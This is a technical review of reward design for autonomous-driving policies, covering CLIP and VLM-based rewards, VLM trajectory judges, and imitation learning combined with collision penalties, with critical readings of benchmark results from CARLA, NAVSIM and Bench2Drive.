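Expert ratings of driving are scarce, and ordinary viewers often misjudge risk. A vision-language model (VLM) can label hundreds of thousands of trajectories and respond to things an engineer's list of features leaves out, such as a road worker waving traffic through a red light. Researchers have used VLMs to score how well a picture of the scene matches a sentence and to pick the best of several trajectories. They have also used VLMs as the starting point for models trained to score driving.

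### Matching a picture to a sentence

The simplest design uses CLIP, a model with one network for images and another for text. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers, and CLIP's training on captioned images makes the two lists similar when the caption fits the picture. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$R(o) = \text{sim}\big(f_I(o), f_L(l)\big) = \frac{f_I(o)^\top f_L(l)}{\|f_I(o)\|\,\|f_L(l)\|}$$

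Here $o$ is a picture of the scene, $l$ is a sentence describing the goal, and $f_I$ and $f_L$ are the image and text networks. The result lies between −1 and 1.

The sentence describing the goal is hard to choose, because "drive safely" doesn't describe any particular picture. A crash is easier to picture, so LORD, a 2024 method by Ye and colleagues, uses a description $l^-$ of a dangerous scene and penalises any observation $o$ that resembles it. The reward becomes $-\text{sim}(f_I(o), f_L(l^-))$. But a parked car doesn't look like a crash, so the policy can get a high reward by staying still.

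VLM-RL, which followed soon after, uses a good sentence $l^+$ and a bad one $l^-$ together:

$$R(o) = \alpha\,\text{sim}\big(f_I(o), f_L(l^+)\big) - \beta\,\text{sim}\big(f_I(o), f_L(l^-)\big)$$

*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a sequel by the same group, sets both weights to 0.5. Its sentences are "the road is clear with no car accidents" and "two cars have collided with each other on the road".

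This reward cannot measure speed, because it depends on a single picture. Two cars three metres apart look the same whether the gap is closing at 5 km/h or 50. The reward also measures distance poorly, because neither sentence specifies what distance is too close, and CLIP learned from image captions, which seldom give the gap between two cars in metres.

Engineers therefore add speed by hand. DriveVLM-RL rescales the similarity score to between 0 and 1, using limits of about −0.1 and 0.2, and multiplies it by the car's top speed to get a target speed. Suppose a clear road scores 0.30 on the good sentence and 0.18 on the bad one, and a road with a car close ahead scores 0.27 and 0.25. Half the difference gives similarity scores of 0.06 and 0.01. With a top speed of 30 km/h, the targets are 16 km/h and 11 km/h. If the upper limit were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the target on the clear road would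 rise to 24 km/h, so the car's speed depends strongly on a limit that the team set by trial.

The full reward multiplies four hand-designed factors: how closely the car matches the target speed, how near it is to the lane centre, how well its heading follows the road and how little it sways. A collision replaces the product with a large penalty.

### Similarity rewards in simulation

Fixed sentences about car crashes don't cover every hazard. *DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) has a small VLM write a new pair of sentences whenever the scene differs enough from recent ones. One sentence describes the present danger and the other the ideal outcome. *DriveMind* also rewards actions that a small network predicts will bring the next picture closer to the ideal.

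DriveVLM-RL calls its VLM when an object detector finds a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or any of eight kinds of animal. The VLM, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, takes several recent camera frames and describes the risk, usually by choosing or adapting one of ten prepared sentences. CLIP then compares the camera image with that description.

Both teams trained policies with reinforcement learning in Town 2 of the CARLA simulator and tested them there. DriveMind's traffic contained only vehicles, while DriveVLM-RL's also had pedestrians, motorcycles and bicycles. Each figure in the table is an average over three training runs.

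| Reward | Success with vehicles only | Success in mixed traffic |
|---|---|---|
| LORD | 0% | 0% |
| VLM-RL | 93% | 40% |
| DriveMind | 97% | – |
| DriveVLM-RL | – | 57% |
| Hand-tuned weighted sum (Chen-SAC) | 8% | 50% |
| Hand-made smoothness reward (ChatScene-PPO) | 63% | 40% |
| Reward code written by a language model (Revolve) | 83% | 40% |

The newest methods lead by a small margin. DriveMind's four-point advantage over VLM-RL is within the variation between runs. The mixed-traffic test used ten routes, and its 57% success rate represents 17 successes in 30 drives, compared with 15 for the hand-tuned sum. That sum did far better in the harder traffic than in the easier traffic, which suggests that the results depend heavily on how each team trained and tested its baselines.

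DriveVLM-RL's clearer advantage is that its crashes are less severe. Its average impact speed was 1.8 km/h, compared with 10.1 for VLM-RL and 16.0 for the hand-tuned sum. But it crashed in 20% of drives, compared with 10% for VLM-RL. In four towns not used in training, its crashes were still milder on average, but it succeeded in only 5.8% of drives, compared with 14.3% for the smoothness reward.

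These rewards depend heavily on their hand-made parts. When Wasif and colleagues removed DriveMind's factors for speed, lane position, heading and stability, success fell from 97% to zero and the car barely moved. When they instead removed the comparison with sentences, success fell to 67%. In their tests, LORD averaged only 0.17 km/h, while a version with a speed term averaged 18.9 km/h and succeeded in 67% of drives. So the comparison with sentences helps when other terms already reward moving and staying in the lane, but it doesn't teach the policy to do these things by itself.

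More VLM labels do not necessarily improve the reward. When Huang and colleagues called the VLM on every frame instead of only when the detector fired, success fell from 57% to 30%, though this was a single run. They attribute the drop to spurious warnings on empty roads and labels that arrived too late to match the policy being trained.

DriveVLM-RL also tested whether sentences describing danger could replace a collision penalty. Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist carried no penalty and did not end the drive. DriveVLM-RL had 476 such collisions during training, VLM-RL had 608 and the smoothness reward had 556. DriveVLM-RL's count varied by about 176 between runs, so the improvement is uncertain. Near the end of training, 27% of its drives still included at least one of these collisions. That rate would be unacceptable on a road, and it gives little support to the idea that describing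 danger can replace a penalty.

### Picking the best of twelve trajectories

Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, used a VLM to make training pairs in *VL-DPO* (2026). They had a motion-prediction model generate 12 trajectories for the car in each scene. They then gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro front-camera panoramas from five moments one second apart, 12 overhead drawings with one trajectory each, the route instruction and the car's speed. The prompt had seven steps, from describing the scene to listing hazards and finally choosing a trajectory.

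Each choice produced 11 pairs, with the chosen trajectory preferred to each of the others. The team trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization. Pairing the trajectories this way gets a lot of training data from one judgment, but one mistake produces up to 11 wrong pairs. Gemini also doesn't rank the rejected trajectories, so a near-copy of the chosen one counts as no better than a crash.

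Before training on Gemini's choices, the team compared them with the human ratings in Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset. Gemini's picks averaged 7.30 on the Rater Feedback Score, while the planner's most likely trajectory averaged 7.23. Picking at random from the 12 trajectories would average 7.08. Picking the most central of the 12 averaged 7.29, so on this measure Gemini did almost no better than a rule that uses no information about the scene.

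Gemini's picks were closer to the top-rated human trajectory, averaging 2.95 metres of error over five seconds, compared with 3.19 metres for the most likely trajectory. Xu and colleagues point out that the rater score doesn't reflect further improvement once a plan is within its tolerance. That may explain part of the difference between the two measures.

Fine-tuning had a larger effect:

| Training after the initial stage | Rater Feedback Score | Average error (m) |
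|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 3.19 |
| Gemini's preferences only | 7.44 | 3.79 |
| Imitating the top-rated trajectory | 7.84 | 3.08 |
| Imitation plus human preferences | 8.01 | 2.67 |
| Imitation plus Gemini's preferences | 8.16 | 2.88 |

Nearly two-thirds of the rise in rater score from 7.29 to 8.16 came from imitating trajectories that people rated highly. Gemini's preferences added the rest, but on their own they made the average error worse. Using Gemini's preferences instead of human ones gave a better rater score but a worse average error. Human raters scored only three trajectories per scene, so we can't tell from this comparison whether Gemini's judgments were better or just more numerous. The rater score also doesn't check for collisions, so these results don't show that Gemini's choices made the planner safer.

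### Training a judge for driving

General-purpose VLMs get little training in scoring trajectories, so some teams train one specifically for this. Much of this work responds to the limits of EPDMS, the rule-based score used by NAVSIM, a benchmark that tests plans on recorded scenes. EPDMS fails a car on lane-keeping if the car stays more than half a metre from the lane centre for over two seconds, even while passing a stopped van. The human drivers in NAVSIM's test set score almost perfectly on collisions but only 0.87 out of 1 on lane-keeping.

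In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 5,730 pairs of trajectories from scenes where that score seemed to mislead. Each pair contains the recorded human trajectory and an artificial one that differs in progress and sometimes in lane-keeping. They then fine-tuned a VLM to pick the better trajectory, first with worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model matched the human label on 76% of the test pairs.

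One member of the team labelled all 1,166 test pairs, but no one labelled the training pairs by hand. For the 2,626 training pairs that involved a trade-off with lane-keeping, the team assumed that the human trajectory was better. GPT-5 labelled the other 1,938, following instructions that the team had distilled from the annotator's guideline. When tested, GPT-5 agreed with the annotator 82% of the time.

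In the test set, the annotator preferred the recorded human trajectory in 912 pairs, or 78%. A judge that could only recognise human driving, and not which trajectory suited the scene, could therefore score slightly higher than DriveCritic's 76%. That score is still an achievement, because the model's input doesn't identify the human trajectory. But most of the training labels reward choosing the human trajectory, so a planner trained on DriveCritic's choices might gain little beyond what ordinary imitation provides.

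*DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a smaller judge that scores one trajectory at a time. The team, from Tsinghua University and the carmaker Xiaomi, collected about 200,000 examples. They added artificial trajectories and planner outputs to the recorded drives because a judge trained only on good driving can't learn to recognise bad driving.

The model has one billion parameters. It receives the front camera image, the car's speed and acceleration, the navigation instruction and the trajectory as a list of positions. It writes its reasoning first, then its scores. During training, the team made the model's internal representation of the scene more similar to that of a separate model of 3D geometry, which slightly improved its accuracy in judging collisions and whether the car leaves the road.

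DriveReward mostly learns to imitate a rule-based score. Of the seven labels on each trajectory, a simulator computes five (collisions, staying on drivable road, progress, time-to-collision and comfort), and another rule checks whether the car followed its navigation instruction. Only the legality label, which covers red lights and solid lane lines, comes from a VLM, the much larger Qwen3.5.

That can still be useful, because the simulator needs the exact positions of all nearby road users, while DriveReward needs only a camera image and the car's own data. The team tested DriveReward as a reward for reinforcement learning on Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark.

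| Reward used in training | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 40.2 | 14.5% |
| Score predicted by DriveReward | 51.4 | 20.8% |
| Score computed by rules | 55.0 | 25.0% |
| Rules plus DriveReward's legality and navigation scores | 57.1 | 27.2% |

In a simulator it had never been trained on, DriveReward improved the driving score about three-quarters as much as the exact rules did. Where the rules were available, adding DriveReward to them was more useful than replacing them with it. The table doesn't separate legality from navigation, so we can't say how much of the last gain came from a VLM's judgment. Every version trained with reinforcement learning drove much less comfortably than the imitation-only policy, and the best-scoring one was the least comfortable.

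DriveReward was much less useful for choosing a trajectory during driving. When it chose among four trajectories in each scene, it raised one planner's NAVSIM score from 90.3 to 90.5. A perfect selector would have raised the score to 93.0.

### How well VLMs judge collisions

Chen and colleagues also tested general-purpose open VLMs with two to eight billion parameters, without training them on the task. These models classified collisions correctly 30% to 64% of the time, and correctly judged whether the car stayed on drivable road 59% to 64% of the time. DriveReward reached 81% on both, so it was still wrong nearly one time in five. Its accuracy on legality was 98%, but this measures agreement with Qwen3.5's labels, which may be wrong. Violations are also rare in the data, so a judge that called everything legal would get a high score.

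Larger models don't necessarily agree with people either. In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked annotators whether clips of human driving were reasonable in context, then compared their answers with the scores of several automatic judges on 1,083 two-second samples. The table gives the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen reasonable sample above a randomly chosen unreasonable one, which would be 50% for guessing.

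| Judge | Reasonable sample scored higher |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 56.6% |
| NAVSIM's rule-based score | 57.7% |
| DriveJudge | 78.9% |

GPT-5.4's higher accuracy of 76.7% is no better than a judge would get by approving every sample, since 76.7% of the samples were reasonable. The test is hard because the team deliberately chose moments when human driving scored badly on the rules. It therefore provides little evidence about obvious crashes, and it puts the rule-based score at a disadvantage. Newer general-purpose models may do better.

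DriveJudge works differently from the other judges. Its VLM doesn't score the driving. It decides which of seven rules apply to the scene, and ordinary software computes the scores:

$$S = \frac{\sum_m g_m w_m s_m}{\sum_m g_m w_m}$$

Here $s_m$ is the score on rule $m$, $w_m$ is its weight, and $g_m$ is 1 if the VLM marks the rule as relevant and 0 otherwise. Suppose a car moves partly out of its lane to pass a parked van and follows every other rule perfectly. With equal weights, the car scores 0.86 because it fails one of the seven rules. If the VLM sets $g_m$ to 0 for the lane rule, the car scores 1.

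This split seems sensible because the VLM identifies what is happening in the scene, while distances are calculated geometrically. A version with two billion parameters scored 78.0%, almost as well as one with eight billion, which suggests that the VLM's task is fairly easy. However, the formula treats the collision rule like any other. With equal weights, failing it alone lowers the total no more than failing the lane rule alone, and the VLM could switch it off. For a training reward, an engineer should keep the collision rule on in every scene and multiply the total by it, as NAVSIM's score does.

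The wording of a prompt can also change what a judge detects. The sentence VLM-RL uses to describe bad driving mentions two cars colliding. In the test without collision penalties, VLM-RL had the fewest crashes with vehicles and the most with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. GPT-5's 82% agreement with the DriveCritic annotator likewise depended on detailed instructions, so it partly measures how well GPT-5 follows the annotator's guideline. Before trusting a VLM's labels, a team could reword the prompt, shuffle the order of the trajectories, and count how often the labels change.

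### Where each verdict comes from

Two systems can both claim a VLM judge while relying on it for very different things.

| System | What the VLM or CLIP judges | What comes from elsewhere | Needed while driving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-RL, DriveMind | Whether the picture matches a sentence | Speed, lane position, heading, stability | No |
| DriveVLM-RL | The same, plus what the hazard is | The same, plus object detection | No |
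| VL-DPO | Which of 12 trajectories is best | Map, positions of traffic, human-rated trajectories | No |
| DriveCritic | Which of two trajectories is better | Rule-based scores as an input, assumed labels for lane trade-offs | Only to choose between plans |
| DriveReward | Legality | The other six labels | Only to choose between plans |
| DriveJudge | Which rules apply | Rule scores, people's verdicts | No |

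Qwen3.5 was given the rule-based scores and pictures marking the exact points of collision before it wrote DriveReward's training explanations, so it was justifying answers that software had already worked out. The explanations are still useful for training, since DriveReward's accuracy on collisions fell from 81% to 71% without them. But a convincing explanation from the finished model isn't evidence that the score beside it is right.

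### Cheap labels and their risks

The strongest argument for a VLM judge is that it can label scenes for which nobody has written a rule, and can label more of them than human raters can. But DriveVLM-RL's setup labels only about one moment per second, so labelling a million moments would take more than 11 days. That is one reason to call the VLM only when a detector finds something important.

The judge and the planner may share blind spots. DriveReward is built on InternVL3, and so are two of the three policies trained with it on NAVSIM. If InternVL3 tends to miss cyclists in shadow, the policy may drive at one and the judge may still score that highly. The third policy, which comes from a different family of models, improved by about as much as the other two. The benchmark scores therefore show no sign of this problem, but they wouldn't reveal it if the benchmark had few cyclists in shadow.

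A policy can also learn to exploit the score. When Huang and colleagues removed the hand-made driving factors and kept only the similarity scores, they found that the car could earn a high reward by staying almost still, since the road ahead stayed clear. It had few collisions, but they happened at 9.5 km/h on average. Yang and colleagues warn in their survey that a policy can raise a combined score by exploiting one easy component without driving any better.

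A judge that runs in the car must be fast. According to Huang and colleagues, a VLM takes 0.5 to 2 seconds to answer, while a car's controls need updating every 0.02 to 0.1 seconds. At 50 km/h, the car would travel between 7 and 28 metres before the answer arrived. DriveVLM-RL and VL-DPO therefore use the VLM only in training. The policy then learns any mistakes the VLM makes, and the car has no judge to detect them.

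In *Judge, Then Drive*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the judge while the car is driving. Their model, CriticVLA, uses a single one-billion-parameter network to propose a trajectory, list its risks and then correct it. It completed 73% of Bench2Drive's routes successfully, compared with 67% for the best earlier systems in the comparison. The team trained it on 12.9 million trajectories, which software labelled by comparing each one with an expert's route and checking geometrically for collisions. These labels gave the judge information that the original planner lacked, which may be why the network can usefully correct its own plans. But if the cameras or image encoder miss a pedestrian, neither the plan nor the critique will account for that pedestrian.

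## Training a driving policy on imitation plus a collision penalty

A learned reward has to cover everything that matters in driving, from lane position to comfort. Engineers can instead have the policy learn most of this by copying recorded human driving, then add a hand-written penalty for collisions and leaving the road, which the recordings almost never contain.

### Why neither part is enough alone

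A policy trained only to imitate learns from very few dangerous situations. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, note that the car goes straight in 73.9% of the scenes in nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van in only a handful of recordings, the policy has few examples of how to respond.

Small errors also compound. A car travelling at 15 metres per second and heading one degree off course drifts sideways by 26 centimetres a second, so after four seconds it is about a metre out of place. Human drivers correct such errors much sooner, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from that position. The policy's actions there are therefore unreliable, and a bad one takes the car even further from anything in the recordings.

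The usual imitation loss also ignores the direction of an error. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car braking behind another. Stopping a metre past where the human stopped has the same loss as stopping a metre short of it, but only the first is likely to cause a collision.

A policy trained only on penalties can, like LORD's, avoid them by barely moving. If the car does move, it may leave its lane or swerve, because the policy is penalized only when the car gets too close to something.

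### The combined objective

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, added the two together in what they believed was the first use of the combination on large amounts of real driving data. Their policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}\left[\log \pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

The first term is the reward that the policy collects in its own simulated driving, where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount on later steps. The second is higher when the policy assigns a high probability to the actions $a$ that human drivers took in the recorded situations $s$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much imitation counts. The reward consists of two penalties:

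$$R = \min(d_{\text{car}} - 1,\ 0) + \text{clip}(-1 - d_{\text{edge}},\ -2,\ 0)$$

Here $d_{\text{car}}$ is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle, and $d_{\text{edge}}$ is how far the car is beyond the edge of the road, which is negative while it is on the road. The "clip" keeps the second penalty between −2 and 0. The penalties start when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or of the road edge. The car loses one point per step while touching another vehicle, whatever its speed, and two points per step when it is a metre or more off the road. The reward has no terms for lanes, traffic lights, comfort or progress, so the policy has to learn these from the recordings.

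To see what $\lambda$ does, suppose that nine out of ten drivers pass a parked car with 0.4 metres to spare, which costs 0.6 points, and the tenth leaves more room, which costs nothing. If $p$ is the policy's probability of passing close, the objective for this one choice is

$$-0.6\,p + \lambda\left[0.9\log p + 0.1\log(1-p)\right]$$

The table shows the best value of $p$ for three weights. In the last column, the situation is 100 times rarer in the recordings than in the policy's own driving, which has the same effect as dividing $\lambda$ by 100.

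| Imitation weight λ | Chance of passing close, common situation | Chance of passing close, rare situation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 15% |
| 1 | 81% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 0.15% |

In the common situation, a weight of 1 leaves the human habit almost intact and a weight of 0.1 mostly removes it. A policy that always takes its more probable action would switch actions at a weight of about 0.375. In the rare situation, the collision penalty dominates at all three weights. Lu and colleagues intended this because the recordings are least useful there.

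However, the weight affects good habits the same way as bad ones. If the street is so narrow that the car must either pass close to the parked car or wait behind it, the numbers stay the same, and with a weight of 0.1 the car usually waits.

### What Waymo's experiment found

Lu and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second clips. To find the dangerous clips, they trained a classifier on about 86,000 human-labelled examples to predict whether Waymo's planner would have a collision or near-miss if it drove the same scene in simulation. They used the classifier's scores to pick the hardest 1%, 10% and 50% of clips.

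The team compared four methods. Two only imitate. Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions, while MGAIL lets the policy drive in simulation and trains it to make its drives resemble the recordings. The third is RL on the penalties alone, and the fourth combines RL with behaviour cloning, making eight RL updates for every imitation update. All four generally did best when trained on the hardest 10% of clips, and the table gives those results. A failure is a clip in which the car hits something or leaves the road at least once.

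| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, hardest 50% | Failures, unselected clips | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.5% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| RL only | 4.3% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Combined | 2.6% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest 1% of clips, the combined method failed 38% less often than MGAIL and 40% less often than RL alone. On the unselected clips MGAIL failed slightly less often, though the difference is about as large as the variation between training runs. (The unselected clips came from a separate set of recordings, which may be why failures there are more common than in the hardest half.)

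The policy trained with RL alone swerved, accelerated abruptly and covered only 71% of the distance that the human drivers did. In one scene it slowed down in the middle of an intersection and another car hit it from behind. The combined policy drove more like the recordings but still covered 12% less distance than the human drivers. A slower car meets fewer hazards in ten seconds, so some of the improvement in safety may come from driving less far. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without making the policy much less safe, but it gave the designers another weight to choose.

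Lu and colleagues also sorted 40 failures of the combined policy and 40 of MGAIL by cause. The combined policy left the road in two of its failures, compared with eight for MGAIL, and clipped something at its side in eight, compared with 16. But seven of its failures came from moving into another lane, which caused none of MGAIL's. The reward has no lane term, so a policy can avoid a penalty by swerving into another lane, and imitation did not fully prevent this.

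In 15 more of the combined policy's failures, another vehicle hit the car, compared with six for MGAIL. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not react when the car drove differently from the original driver. Some of these collisions might not have happened on a real road, so the simulation may understate the benefit of the penalty.

The simple reward took some tuning. A penalty that grew with proximity worked better than a fixed penalty for each accident, and the collision and off-road terms had to be roughly balanced. The discount $\gamma$ was 0.92 per step. If the policy acted 15 times a second, the rate of the recordings, a collision two seconds away would count for only 8% as much as an immediate one, so the penalty would do little to make the policy slow down early.

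### Keeping a fine-tuned policy close to its starting point

Most later work first trains a policy by imitation and then improves it with RL, subtracting a penalty for straying from the imitation policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

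The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the new policy matches the imitation policy, and grows as the new policy favours actions to which the imitation policy gives low probability. It applies in every situation the new policy reaches, whereas Lu and colleagues' imitation term applies only in recorded situations. It therefore guides the new policy in unfamiliar situations too, but the imitation policy may be unreliable there.

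Suppose a pedestrian is crossing and the imitation policy brakes only 2% of the time. If the penalty for driving on is one point, the best policy under this objective brakes 5% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and 75% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.2. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the imitation policy, so it can preserve the mistakes that RL is supposed to correct.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that without a penalty for departing from human driving, a policy moved steadily further from it throughout training, even though it learned to finish its routes and avoid collisions. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapted a policy from Boston to Singapore. Larger KL weights made its driving more realistic but less successful, and a weight of 0.08 gave the best balance. *Post-Training and Test-Time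 Scaling of Generative Agent Behavior Models* (2025) describes the same trade-off between avoiding collisions and driving like a human.

A weight that works in one place may not work in another. In the racing paper *Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control* (2026), two of the methods balanced speed and imitation differently on each track with the same weight. The paper's own method, which treats closeness to the demonstrations as a requirement, did not need retuning.

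The simulator matters too. *RAD* (2025) trained a policy with RL in photorealistic reconstructions of real streets and used imitation to keep it close to human driving. The policy's collision rate was a third that of policies trained by imitation alone.

### CRAFT and PaIR-Drive

Collisions are rare even in simulation, so RL can spend most of its time on drives that teach it little. In *CRAFT*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to get a training signal from every moment. Whenever the policy reaches a new situation, software predicts how a group of candidate trajectories would turn out and scores them for safety, efficiency and rule compliance. Training favours candidates that score above the group's average. The predictions can be wrong about how other traffic would react, so a second term corrects the policy after collisions and traffic violations that actually occur in the simulator.

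CRAFT ties the policy to a slowly updated average of itself, which starts as a copy of the imitation policy. In their survey, Yang and colleagues classify this as self-distillation, meaning that the policy acts as its own teacher. The teacher changes with each update. If each update keeps 99.9% of the old teacher, less than 1% of the original remains after 5,000 updates. The tie therefore limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually move from human driving.

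Chen and colleagues tested CRAFT on three existing policies with the Bench2Drive benchmark:

| Policy | Driving score before | Driving score after | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 73.5 | 75.8 | 53.6% | 56.4% |
| MindDrive | 62.6 | 67.5 | 40.5% | 46.4% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 66.4 | 71.1 | 45.5% | 50.5% |

CRAFT achieved the highest overall scores with all three, ahead of three standard RL methods. With CRAFT, SparseDriveV2 succeeded on 11 more of the benchmark's 220 routes. Its success rate rose from 57% to 68% in emergency braking but fell from 44% to 40% in merging.

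The team added the parts of CRAFT to SparseDriveV2 one at a time. The tie alone left the driving score almost unchanged, at 66.5. Scoring the candidates raised it to 68.4, and the correction from real events raised it to 71.1. This suggests that most of the gain came from the rewards, but the team did not report a version with both rewards and no tie, so we can't tell how much the tie helped. The benefits also shrank in new scenarios, with CRAFT raising the Bench2Drive score by only 0.6 points after training on a different set.

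The imitation and RL objectives can conflict when they train a single network. Lian and colleagues' PaIR-Drive gives each its own branch. The imitation branch learns to predict the human trajectory. The RL branch learns changes to a starting trajectory, such as moving left or slowing down, that would raise its score in a simulator. The starting trajectory is the human's during training and the imitation branch's in use. A reward model then picks the final plan.

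The team tested this on NAVSIM, whose original score is

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

The terms measure avoiding at-fault collisions (NC), staying on drivable road (DAC), progress (EP), time-to-collision (TTC) and comfort (C). The imitation policy Transfuser scored 84.0 out of 100. Ordinary RL fine-tuning raised this to 87.9. PaIR-Drive raised it to 89.7, but its comfort score fell from 100 to 93.1.

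Some of PaIR-Drive's benefit comes from choosing among plans rather than from its separate branches. In a test with a stronger imitation policy and the newer EPDMS score, adding only the reward model raised the score from 84.3 to 87.0. This was about half the improvement of the full system, which chose from a larger set of plans and reached 89.6.

### DriveDPO's mixture of similarity and safety

DriveDPO chooses from 8,192 trajectories that represent common patterns of human driving. In each training scene, it gives every candidate a target probability based on how closely the candidate matches the human's path and how well it scores in NAVSIM:

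$$p(a) \propto \text{Sim}(a)^{0.1} \times \text{PDMS}(a)^{1.0}, \qquad \text{Sim}(a) \propto e^{-\|a - \hat a\|}$$

Here $\hat a$ is the human trajectory, $\|a - \hat a\|$ is the distance between the two trajectories, and the exponents are the hand-set weights. Suppose one candidate follows the human exactly but has a PDMS of 0.8, while another has a perfect 1.0. The second has the higher target unless it is more than about 0.8 metres from the human's path at each of the trajectory's eight points. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, a candidate with a PDMS of zero gets a target of zero no matter how closely it follows the human. Lu and colleagues' objective adds its terms, so a large enough imitation weight can outweigh the collision penalty.

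After training the policy to match these targets, Shang and colleagues fine-tuned it with direct preference optimization. The policy proposes 1,024 trajectories, and the one with the highest target becomes the preferred example. The rejected example is the trajectory closest to the human's among those with a PDMS below 0.3, which teaches the policy to distinguish safe driving from unsafe driving that looks similar. The policy would learn little from rejecting the trajectory with the lowest target, because that trajectory would be absurd.

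| Training | Collision score | Drivable-road score | Overall PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 82.5 |
| Rules only | 95.3 | 97.3 | 87.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 97.3 | 88.8 |
| Both, plus preference pairs with the lowest-ranked trajectory rejected | 98.4 | 97.5 | 89.3 |
| Both, plus preference pairs with a human-like unsafe trajectory rejected | 98.5 | 98.1 | 90.0 |

Training on the rules alone produced a worse collision score than imitation alone, even though the rules include avoiding collisions. Shang and colleagues attribute this to aggressive driving, and the rules-only policy did make the most progress. Even a small weight on imitation corrected it. This is good evidence that human recordings contain safety information that the rules miss.

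The results were less impressive in Bench2Drive, where the policy's actions affect what happens next. DriveDPO completed 30.6% of routes successfully and an older method, TCP, completed 30.0%, a difference of one or two routes out of 220.

*Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels individual trajectories as desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs. Its reward also gives imitation a hand-set weight of 0.1. Fine-tuning raised the PDMS of its planner, EMPlan, from 88.3 to 89.6, but the paper tests the planner only on NAVSIM, which also supplied the scores used in training.

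### What IRL-VLA's reward model learns

Jiang, Heng and colleagues (2025) fitted the reward model in *IRL-VLA* to scores from NAVSIM's rule-based simulator, although the name suggests a reward inferred from human demonstrations.

The training trajectories came from the imitation-trained planner and from common patterns in human driving. The simulator scored each one on eight of the nine parts of EPDMS, and a network learned to predict those scores from camera images and the trajectory. Human driving influenced which trajectories were used for training, but the network learned to give a human-like trajectory a low score if it broke the simulator's rules.

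With the model, RL takes less compute because each trajectory can be scored without running the simulator. But the model can at best reproduce the simulator's criteria for good driving, and it adds its own prediction errors. The table shows how RL with this model changed the planner's scores on NAVSIM's harder test set.

| Score | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 74.4 | 74.9 |
| Progress | 83.9 | 96.2 |
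| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 98.3 | 96.9 |
| Staying on drivable road | 92.4 | 91.3 |
| Time-to-collision | 97.1 | 96.2 |
| Extended comfort | 76.0 | 72.4 |

The planner made much more progress but became slightly worse at avoiding collisions and staying on the road. This may be because the reward, which the paper describes as a weighted sum of the predicted scores, lets progress make up for a collision, whereas the benchmark multiplies by the collision score. Extended comfort, the one part of the score that the reward model left out, also fell.

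The half-point gain depended on the weight of the imitation loss during RL. Jiang and colleagues tried three weights, and the overall score was 73.9 with a weight of 1.0, 74.9 with 0.5 and 73.4 with 0.1, so RL lowered the score at two of the three. With only 136 test scenes, the gain at 0.5 could easily be the result of picking the best of three scores.

### How far a simple penalty can go

The compromise works because imitation covers everything the designer did not write down. Lu and colleagues' policy had no rule about red lights, yet running a red light caused only one of the 40 failures they examined. Imitation also lets the designer leave out many of the questionable terms that Knox and colleagues found in hand-made rewards, such as penalties for changing lanes.

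But imitation also copies any bad habit that the penalty does not cover. Lu and colleagues' collision penalty begins at a distance of one metre. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, ten metres behind another, is only a third of a second behind it, yet it is not penalised until it is about to crash. If the recorded drivers tailgate, the policy will probably tailgate too, unless the simulated car ahead often brakes hard enough to cause a collision.

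RL can correct a habit when the reward includes a rule against it. Lian and colleagues found recordings in NAVSIM of a person driving on the wrong side of the road in Singapore and another turning left through a red light in Las Vegas. They applied PaIR-Drive's RL branch directly to human trajectories from scenes where the human driver had scored badly. The traffic-light score rose from 70.4 to 77.5 and the lane-keeping score from 46.2 to 66.5. Most of the traffic-light violations remained, even though the benchmark penalises them.

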